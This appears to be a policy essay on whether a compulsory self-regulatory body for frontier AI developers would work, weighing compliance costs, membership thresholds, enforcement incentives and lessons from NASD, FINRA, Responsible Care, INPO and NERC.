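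A central body might also protect the companies that already dominate the market, because much of the cost of complying with safety rules is fixed. A developer needs much the same tests, documents and audits whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose the rules cost every developer $20 million a year in fees, staff and audits. One developer has revenue of $20 billion and another has $50 million. These numbers are invented. The cost as a share of revenue is

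$20 million is 0.1 per cent of the large developer's $20 billion, but 40 per cent of the small developer's $50 million.

The large developer could even make money from the rules. If the small one closed and all its customers switched to the large one, they would bring in $50 million in revenue. If half of that were profit, the large developer would gain $25 million from rules that cost it $20 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

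The effect is weaker when several large companies share the gain. Four companies would together pay $80 million, so they would have to drive out four such laboratories to come out ahead. Keeping out a newcomer that might have become a serious competitor would be worth much more. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has accused the leading developers of using their safety campaign to lock out competitors.

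Incumbents that define "frontier" can decide which companies must comply. They could set a low threshold that catches smaller rivals, for whom compliance is expensive, or choose one that misses some of their own products. For example, a threshold based on training compute might exempt a small model trained on a much larger model's answers. 李 reports fears that SAFA, which would set its own threshold, could become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers in particular could find it hard to help write the standards.

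### What a central body's supporters can answer

Revenue is a poor measure of what a frontier laboratory can afford, because most of its money may come from investors. If the small developer in the example spends $1 billion on computing, the rules add only 2 per cent to that cost. Thomas says the computing for a frontier model costs billions, so any company able to train one can also afford to comply.

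Laboratories that train smaller models could be exempt. Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, would cover only developers above a clearly defined capability or compute threshold, leaving out startups that use someone else's model and researchers who experiment with open systems. He also says members shouldn't control the threshold. That would address much of the worry about incumbents, provided the government has people who can set the threshold sensibly.

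Thomas's levy on computing power could replace membership fees, so that companies paid roughly in proportion to the computing they used. FINRA scales its main fees in a similar way, and most of its members are small. A compulsory body therefore doesn't have to eliminate small firms, though it may still put them at a disadvantage.

The table adds a small firm that downloads a large open-weight model and retrains it, perhaps to summarise medical records. All the figures are invented. The levy is 0.5 per cent of spending on computing.

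| | Large developer | Small laboratory | Firm that retrains an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| Yearly spending on computing | $5 billion | $1 billion | $200,000 |
| $20 million compliance cost, compared with computing | 0.4 per cent | 2 per cent | 100 times as much |
| Levy | $25 million | $5 million | $1,000 |

The argument about training costs fails for a firm that retrains an open model, because someone else paid for the original training. Complying with the rules would cost the firm a hundred times what it spends on computing. The levy would be trivial, but it would fund only the central body, and the firm would still have to pay for its own testing and paperwork.

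A threshold might not spare the firm either. Its model could be about as capable as the original, so a capability threshold could catch it, and a compute threshold would too if it counted the original training. Hoefer's exemption for startups that use someone else's model would cover the firm, but it would also cover a startup that retrained the same model to remove its safeguards.

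## What would make membership compulsory

The threshold for membership only matters if the companies above it have to join. Firms have to join FINRA because federal law bars them from dealing in securities with the public unless they are members. The ban is hard to evade because a broker needs customers, someone to trade with, and access to a clearing house, which makes sure that the shares and the money change hands. Exchanges can't admit an unregistered broker, and clearing houses deal with registered brokers, banks and other supervised institutions. FINRA's members can't share commissions with an unregistered firm. A customer who discovers that their broker was unregistered can ask a court to undo the trade.

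An unregistered broker therefore has to find partners who will risk their own registration. An AI developer needs chip and electricity suppliers, staff and customers, but none of them has to check whether it belongs to a self-regulatory organisation.

### What skipping the tests is worth

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to release a model. Their payoffs are also hypothetical and represent profit on an arbitrary scale.

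| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 4 each | Alder 1, Birch 6 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 6, Birch 1 | 3 each |

If Birch tests, Alder gets 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder gets 3 by skipping and 1 by testing. Alder therefore gets 2 more by skipping, whatever Birch does. The same is true for Birch, so both skip and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

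Suppose an SRO requires its members to test and expels any that don't. The penalty for staying outside has to be more than 2, or both companies will stay outside. With a penalty of 3, a company that skips testing gets 3 rather than the 4 it would get by testing if its rival tests, and 0 rather than 1 if its rival also skips. A members-only benefit of the same size works equally well, because each company's choice depends on the difference between the payoffs for members and outsiders. If outsiders escape the penalty half the time, the penalty has to be more than 4.

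Some penalties also depend on who else has joined. The trade discounts that drew dealers into NASD, FINRA's predecessor, were valuable because most other dealers belonged. Suppose Alder loses 3 by staying out if Birch is a member and nothing if Birch isn't, and the same goes for Birch. If both are in, neither wants to leave, because it would get 3 instead of 4. If both are out, neither wants to join alone, because it would get 1 instead of 3. Peer pressure can therefore keep members in a body even when it isn't enough to start one. The accident at Three Mile Island prompted the nuclear operators to start theirs.

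### Barring outsiders from the market

A law against releasing a model without belonging to the SRO would clearly cost an outsider more than 2, because the outsider would lose the American sales that made staying out attractive. A public release is also easy to detect, but it is harder to tell whether a company is using an untested model internally. A developer could gain a lot from such use if the model speeds up its research.

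The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how much pressure the government can apply through market access. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer from the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). When the restrictions ended, the company said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release (Fortune, 2026). It may have been willing to do so anyway, but the timing suggests that losing the market for two and a half weeks influenced the decision. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the government's review framework, because the framework is backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

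That threat gives developers a reason to cooperate with officials. They would have a reason to join an SRO only if officials acted against non-members and not against members, which nothing obliges officials to do. The draft order the administration circulated over the summer called for an SRO of companies producing state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if President Trump had signed it, a later president could have revoked it, so a company that disliked the rules might have decided to wait.

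### Federal contracts and computing power

The president could tell agencies to buy only from members, but the federal government is a small customer for the largest developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* lists a $200 million award to Anthropic from the Defense Department and $18,960 from the State Department. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, so the two awards would be about 1.4 per cent of it even if all the money arrived in one year.

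Several agencies stopped using Anthropic's Claude early in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management removed it from its list of AI tools and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Codex, according to an earlier edition of the report by the Congressional Research Service (2026). Losing business to a direct rival harms a company more than just losing the business, but the Service thought the financial effect on Anthropic might not be significant, even counting government contractors that dropped its models. Procurement could matter more to a smaller developer that sells mainly to government.

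Computing power is the closest equivalent to a clearing house. Developers need it to train models and run them for customers, and only a few companies sell enough of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. A developer that rents most of its computing power couldn't stay out for long if every large cloud provider refused to serve non-members.

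This would work less well against a developer with its own data centres. Google and Meta already have large ones, and a chip rule would reach them only when they wanted new chips, perhaps a year or two later. Google also sells computing to other developers, so it would be enforcing the rule against its own competitors. Cloud providers might need a law to make them take part, both because they would be turning away good customers and because a joint refusal to deal could violate antitrust law. (Rules for the models that cloud providers host for outsiders are a separate matter.)

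### Lawsuits, insurance and the right to cooperate

A shield from lawsuits is worth what a developer expects to lose without one. If a company sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, the shield is worth about $100 million a year to it. That is less than a company with billions in revenue might gain by launching a few weeks before a rival. Not every developer wants a shield, either. In the regulatory framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity or a presumption against liability.

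An industry standard could make developers that don't join easier to sue. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments such as the White House accord can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If most developers run a certain test before release, someone harmed by an untested model has a better argument that its developer was careless. Such a claim needs no new law, though nobody knows how courts would treat it.

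The nuclear insurer can make operators belong to INPO because federal law requires them to carry insurance. AI developers have no comparable duty to insure against a catastrophe, so a rich developer could go without a policy if an insurer demanded membership. Congress would have to make insurance compulsory to give the insurer similar power, and it could instead make membership compulsory directly.

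Antitrust protection mostly makes a body easier to run. It would help a company that wants to agree with its rivals on longer testing, but not one that wants to release first. It would penalise outsiders only if it also let members refuse to deal with them, as the law once let NASD members refuse trade discounts to non-members. Cloud providers could then turn away a developer that hadn't joined. Such a rule would probably be very effective at getting developers to join, but it would also give incumbents a powerful way to keep out competitors.

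Reputation seems to be the weakest pressure on companies to join, since xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a declaration that commits the companies to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Customers have had little reason so far to ask whether a company belongs to such a body, but they might care more if the body published test results.

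Several of these small penalties together might outweigh what a company gains by not joining. They are least likely to do so for a large, rich developer with its own data centres, the kind of company the SRO most needs. Of the measures here, only a law barring release would clearly work on every company. No measure of any kind has been reported for SAFA, and 李 writes that even its membership rules are undecided.

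### Who has to join

A law that makes membership compulsory must define who has to join. Thomas would start with any organisation that maintains a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold he says only a handful of models on the market meet. Anthropic would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, but include only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

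The two rules would catch different companies. The four below are invented.

| | Largest training run (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | Thomas | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established giant | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $8 billion | Joins | Covered |
| Ambitious startup | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $600 million | Joins | Not covered |
| Efficient large company | 4 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Stays out | Covered |
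| Popular small-model company | 6 × 10²⁴ | $700 million | $400 million | Stays out | Not covered |

The startup is plausible because a single training run can cost much less than a company's research budget. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. That is close to the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Thomas wants startups like this one to be members, partly so that they have a say in the rules. Anthropic's test would spare them the cost of membership until they grew, but a company's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous.

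A financial test does have the advantage of applying to companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating frontier firms instead of frontier models, because the frontier moves quickly. Rules could then apply to everything a firm develops, including models for internal use, and to how it manages safety as a whole. A developer couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several models that each fell just below a threshold. It could still dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI, which is hard to measure for a company that builds AI into its search engine.

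Companies will be tempted to stop just short of any fixed rule. Thomas would therefore let the authorities designate individual companies that had clearly arranged their affairs to avoid membership. The government's current review framework relies on designation much more heavily. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", and the benchmarks may be classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the thresholds either. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but a company can't tell in advance whether it will have to comply, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have exempted a company they favour. If designation were used to make membership compulsory, the authorities would need to publish their reasons and give companies a right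 of appeal.

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do and require its developer to join if the results are worrying. Thomas and Anthropic both expect capability to replace or supplement compute eventually. But someone must test the models of companies that aren't members yet, and needs a way to choose which ones to test. Compute and spending can be used to make that first selection, since a developer knows both before its model is finished.

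A capability line could also move with the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 179 models' results on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A rule could cover every developer within, say, 0.55 units of the leader. That would keep the membership small, but it would release a company once its model was about a year behind, even if the model could still help someone build a weapon. A single score for general ability could also miss a model that is ordinary at most things but unusually good at biology.

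### How a compute line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, then matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP will, after *t* years, take

10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the model would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones that first triggered the rule and stay far below the threshold.

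Nobody knows *r* precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found improvements of roughly two to six times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 2.83. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates from about 1.1 to 300. Its best guess is ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and gets about sixty, which means the compute needed halves every two months.

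| Yearly fall | Estimate it matches | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end for both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | Close to the figure quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | High end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Best guess at Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
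| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²² |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long trend. The Epoch AI author admits that one of his own papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A critic has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper estimated.

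Another reason the line might decay more slowly for small developers is that they may gain less from each new method. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern design was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But those experiments were tiny by today's standards, and the savings may not keep growing with scale. A small developer can also save compute by training its model on a larger model's output. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, this preserved 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute.

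A threshold based on training compute also misses later improvements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model can do better if it spends longer working on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Retraining a model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so a company that starts from someone else's published weights may never use enough compute of its own to come near the threshold.

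Lowering the threshold every year would deal with some of this, but it would bring in more and more models. The number of models covered would grow even if the threshold stayed fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them will come from the same few companies, so membership would grow more slowly than the number of models.

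Anthropic's combination seems the best starting point. Setting the compute threshold low allows for it becoming less reliable over time, the financial test exempts small firms, and an agency would review both at least once a year. The scheme would still need a power to designate a small company as a member, with published reasons, if its model turned out to be dangerous. The supervisor should control the threshold, as Thomas proposes, because members who set it would also be choosing who gets to vote.

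### Expelling one of a dozen

When FINRA expels a broker, the broker's customers can move their accounts to one of three thousand others. An AI body might have a dozen members, some with millions of users and contracts across government. A company that wanted to escape the rules might welcome expulsion from a voluntary body. If the law required membership, expulsion would shut down services that hospitals, banks and government agencies use every day.

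Anthropic's suspension in June was a small example of this. The two models had only just become available, and many businesses were still waiting for access. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where such models were starting to change how companies find and fix software flaws. Suspending a defensive tool, even for safety reasons, can leave people less safe for a while.

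Customers could often find a substitute of similar quality. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress at the frontier. But a bank that has built its fraud checks around one model has to test the replacement before relying on it. The remaining developers would also need enough spare computing power to take on millions of new users at once.

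Companies know this, so a penalty they don't expect the SRO to use doesn't deter them. Suppose Alder would lose 10 if expelled, but thinks the SRO is only 10 per cent likely to expel it. The expected loss is 1, and Alder still gains by skipping. A penalty of 3 that Alder thinks is 90 per cent likely has an expected loss of 2.7, which is enough to deter it.

A freeze on new releases is probably the best penalty of that kind. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency stop a developer from deploying further covered models until it had corrected a violation, and restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. Customers would keep the service they had, while the developer fell behind rivals that bring out a new model every few weeks. A freeze wouldn't help if the dangerous model were already in use. The supervisor would then have to cut it off, which would do much less damage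 if the agencies and businesses that depended on it had already tested a second supplier.

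## Whether a dozen companies can police one another

An SRO can deter its members only if it is willing to punish them. But its members pay for it and help choose its board, and critics such as Steele expect them to get their way. This is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. Each firm in an industry stands to gain or lose a lot of money from the rules, so it hires lawyers, lobbyists and experts to influence them. Each member of the public has very little at stake and mostly ignores them. The regulator also needs information that only the firms have, and its staff may hope to work for them one day, so capture doesn't require bribery. Thomas replies that every kind of regulation faces this danger, and that technology companies already influence AI policy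 through opaque lobbying, which an SRO would replace with a public process. But an SRO gives the firms seats on the board from the start, whereas they have to win influence over an agency.

Several American industries have policed themselves for decades, with very different results.

### The Nasdaq dealers

In the early 1990s NASD, FINRA's predecessor, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one and keeps the difference, called the spread. Dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes from 1991 for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never used odd eighths such as ⅛ or ⅜. That kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged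 quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread had been an eighth.

Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The dealers had been policing one another to keep spreads wide. Investigators later found that they had telephoned competitors to complain when those competitors narrowed the spread.

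The SEC (1996) found that NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law. Besides problems with pricing, the SEC criticised NASD for failing to enforce its limits on when dealers could withdraw their quotes, and for weakly enforcing a rule on municipal bond dealers' political contributions. NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement.

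The main reforms tried to separate the dealers from their regulator. In April 1996, NASD moved regulation and the stock market into different subsidiaries, as described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). Public members later gained a majority on NASD's board. But the SEC had supervised NASD all along, and it took two academics with public price data to expose the practice.

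### Madoff and Stanford

Thomas thinks a small membership would make oversight easier, because a fraudster like Bernard Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was a prominent former chairman of Nasdaq, and NASD and its successor, FINRA, regularly examined his brokerage. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist.

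A special committee of FINRA's board reviewed the case in 2009. It acknowledged the limit on FINRA's authority, but found that examiners had come across facts worth pursuing and had not pursued them. It was more critical of FINRA's handling of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. FINRA's staff had received several warnings but held back, partly because they doubted that certificates issued by a foreign bank counted as securities.

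The SEC did no better, and its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and missed the fraud in five examinations or investigations. The two cases are therefore poor evidence that an agency would outperform an SRO, but they show how easily an examiner who looks only at what the rules cover can miss misconduct. An AI developer could similarly do its riskiest work on an internal model or in a subsidiary that the rules don't cover. Thomas's plan to test internal models would close part of that gap.

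### Brokers with a record

Scandals are poor evidence of how an SRO does its everyday work. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the figure was above 15 per cent. Of those with a record, about a third were repeat offenders, and roughly half lost their jobs after the misconduct.

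In the 2016 version of their study, Egan and colleagues found that 44 per cent of financial advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct returned to the industry. NAPA, a trade group for retirement-plan advisers, reports that they did so within a year, and that advisers with a record moved to less reputable firms and took a 10 per cent pay cut. So if 100 advisers committed misconduct, about 50 would lose their jobs and 22 of those would be back within a year. If the other 50 stayed, 72 would still be in the industry, although prior offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

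The study counts settled customer complaints as well as regulatory penalties, and not all of these would justify a ban. It also doesn't compare FINRA's brokers with a group overseen by a government agency, so it can't show that FINRA is unusually lenient. But FINRA controls who may work as a broker, and most people with a misconduct record still work as brokers.

### Chemical plants without penalties

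The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. People who lived away from the plants didn't distinguish between companies, so every company had a reason to want the others to improve.

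The association's members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. The codes set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

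King and Lenox tested the programme with data on toxic emissions that federal law required factories to report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry. Each plant's score was

actual emissions − expected emissions.

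A positive score meant that a plant was dirty for its size and type. This allowed a fair comparison between, say, a large fibre factory and a small gas supplier.

Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no significant effect in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are confident only that membership didn't speed up improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members.

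Membership in a self-regulatory organisation has been described as a possible "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, both get the same credit for joining. Something similar could happen with SAFA if it publishes little more than a list of members.

Responsible Care may have done more for safety than for pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 that adjust for which firms chose to join suggest that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants. They also suggest that members' plants had 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. One possible reason is that a company bears much of the loss when its own plant explodes, while its pollution mostly harms other people.

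The association responded to criticism by adding outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It required outside certification for the whole programme from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with outside coercion, and says his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

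Later research is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, which it could have without reducing its emissions.

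These results raise a problem for Thomas's suggestion that auditors check a developer's procedures because these are easier to verify. Developers may also find it easier to follow rules about procedures without making a model any safer.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, has the best reputation of these bodies. King and Lenox cite a 1994 study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American reactors also became more reliable after operators founded INPO, going from less than 60 per cent of their possible output in 1980 to almost 90 per cent in 2000. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners a strong reason to keep their plants running.

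Peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was to blame, and the chief executive soon left.

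INPO can also involve the regulator. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the NRC, in Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections caught the damage as it developed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

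Nuclear operators have an unusually direct interest in one another's safety. After a serious accident, the NRC might shut similar plants elsewhere. If an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, federal law also requires every operator to contribute, and the contribution can exceed $100 million per reactor. When INPO began, most operators were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor.

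### The grid before and after 2007

The North American electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east. For almost four decades its reliability standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into trees that it had failed to trim. Its control-room alarms had also stopped working, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

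A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and the organisation coordinating the grid in its region had broken NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties, and Congress did so in 2005. The first standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. After a blackout in Florida in 2008, the utility responsible paid $25 million.

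No blackout of that kind and size has happened since, but the two north-eastern blackouts were 38 years apart, so the absence of a third proves little. Texas offers better evidence for compulsory rules. After cold weather disabled power plants there in 2011, staff at NERC and its supervisor, FERC, recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter. NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than four million homes and businesses in Texas, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved NERC's first compulsory cold-weather standards six months later.

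FERC could have ordered NERC to write those standards at any time during the ten years between the two freezes. The stronger powers Thomas would give a supervisor would have helped only if FERC had been willing to use them.

### What separates the cases

| | Penalties | Authority behind the body | One member's failure hurts the others | Outsiders can see conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
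| NASD, early 1990s | Strong, but little used on pricing | SEC, slow to act | No, all dealers gained from wide spreads | Yes, through prices | Failed until outsiders exposed it |
| FINRA, 2005–2015 | Fines, suspensions and bans | SEC | Somewhat | Partly, through published records | Many offenders stayed |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, never used | None enforcing the codes | Yes, through reputation | Emissions yes, management much less | No faster cut in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
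| INPO | Peer pressure and insurance costs | NRC, able to close plants | Yes, strongly | The NRC can, the public mostly can't | Probably good |
| NERC before 2007 | None | None with power over its standards | Yes, physically | Mostly after a failure | Members broke rules without penalty |
| NERC since 2007 | Large fines | FERC | Yes, physically | Through audits and grid data | Better, but slow to add rules |

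Six cases can't establish what makes self-regulation work, but some explanations fit them better than others. A supervisor isn't enough, since NASD had one, and neither is a shared reputation, which the chemical companies had. NASD also had strong penalties, and anyone could see its members' conduct in the price data, but the members made money together from breaking the rules. INPO comes closest to having every favourable condition. Its members suffer from one another's accidents and can see one another's grades, and a regulator can close a plant if peer pressure fails.

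AI developers would meet some of the conditions for policing one another effectively, but not all. Whether penalties have force depends mostly on whether Congress makes membership compulsory. CAISI, the most likely supervisor, is currently too weak to pose much of a threat to developers that break the rules.

A developer's accident would sometimes hurt its rivals. The government's pressure on Anthropic in June soon spread to OpenAI, as Ramzanali and Lenhart describe, and a catastrophe could lead to severe restrictions on every company. But rivals can gain from a smaller setback, as OpenAI and xAI did when a federal agency dropped Claude. Developers therefore share an interest in preventing disasters but have much less interest in helping a competitor through the near misses that come before them.

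Congress could strengthen the shared interest by copying the nuclear pool. If a dozen developers had to split the uninsured damage from any member's accident equally, $12 billion of such damage would cost each of them $1 billion, so they would all want to know how carefully the others were testing. Thomas is sceptical of shared liability on its own, because it needs a complex insurance system to deal with moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when others will pay. In this example, a careless company would pay only a twelfth of the uninsured damage it caused.

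Visible conduct is the condition that AI developers meet least well. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't easily see how a company trained it or uses it internally. King and Lenox could study chemical plants only because the law made factories report their emissions in a standard form. They add that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

### Reporting a rival or looking away

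Thomas argues that competition would help with enforcement because each rule costs some developers more than others, so there will always be a company that benefits from enforcing it. He is probably right that a developer would like to see its rivals investigated, but it also has to consider what those rivals could report in return.

Take the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch again. Alder learns that Birch skipped a required test. If Alder reports it, the SRO delays Birch's launch, and Alder gains 2. But Alder also breaks the rules, and Birch retaliates by reporting it at every later release, so Alder loses 1 each time. After three releases, Alder is worse off than if it had kept quiet. Developers that release a new model every few weeks would reach that point within months, so frequent releases make it easier to keep a truce in which neither reports the other. A developer that followed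 the rules could report Birch safely, at least if Birch had no other way to retaliate.

It is harder to keep a secret when more companies know it. Suppose a dozen developers belong to the body, one breaks a rule, and each of the others that finds out has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69 per cent if all eleven find out, and
1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent if only two do.

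Shared owners and suppliers could make the companies' decisions less independent. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025 and also sells it computing power. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and has invested in several developers. House progressives have drafted a resolution that criticises regulators for not scrutinising such "circular financing", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

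If a penalty reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google's 14 per cent stake would lose $1.4 billion. Google would still benefit from reporting Anthropic if it expected the customers it won from Anthropic to be worth more than that loss. If ties like these made the eleven companies act as four blocs, each with the same 10 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 69 to 34 per cent.

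The Nasdaq dealers had more rivals than AI developers would, and any of them could have attracted customers by offering better prices, but they kept the spreads wide. Such an understanding is easier to reach in a small group, and an antitrust exemption for safety work would give the companies more occasions to meet. The exemption should therefore cover only named subjects, such as tests and incident reports, and officials should be allowed to attend the meetings or read the minutes.

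### The proposed safeguards

Thomas would give independent governors a majority, partly to stop voting blocs of companies with shared owners. NASD's experience supports this, since the dealers had too much influence over their own regulator. But the proposed majority is small, with seven independents to five industry governors, so the industry side would need only two independent votes to win. Independent governors also rely on staff and members for information. Public governors already had a majority for much of Madoff's fraud and throughout the years Egan and colleagues studied.

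Thomas also proposes that the member companies elect the industry governors. He doesn't say how the voting would work, which matters a lot with only a dozen voters. If five seats were open and each company could vote for five candidates, seven companies voting together could take every seat. If each company could vote for only one candidate, any three companies voting together could be sure of electing someone. The second method would give small developers a better chance of winning a seat, and FINRA reserves seats for small firms for much the same reason.

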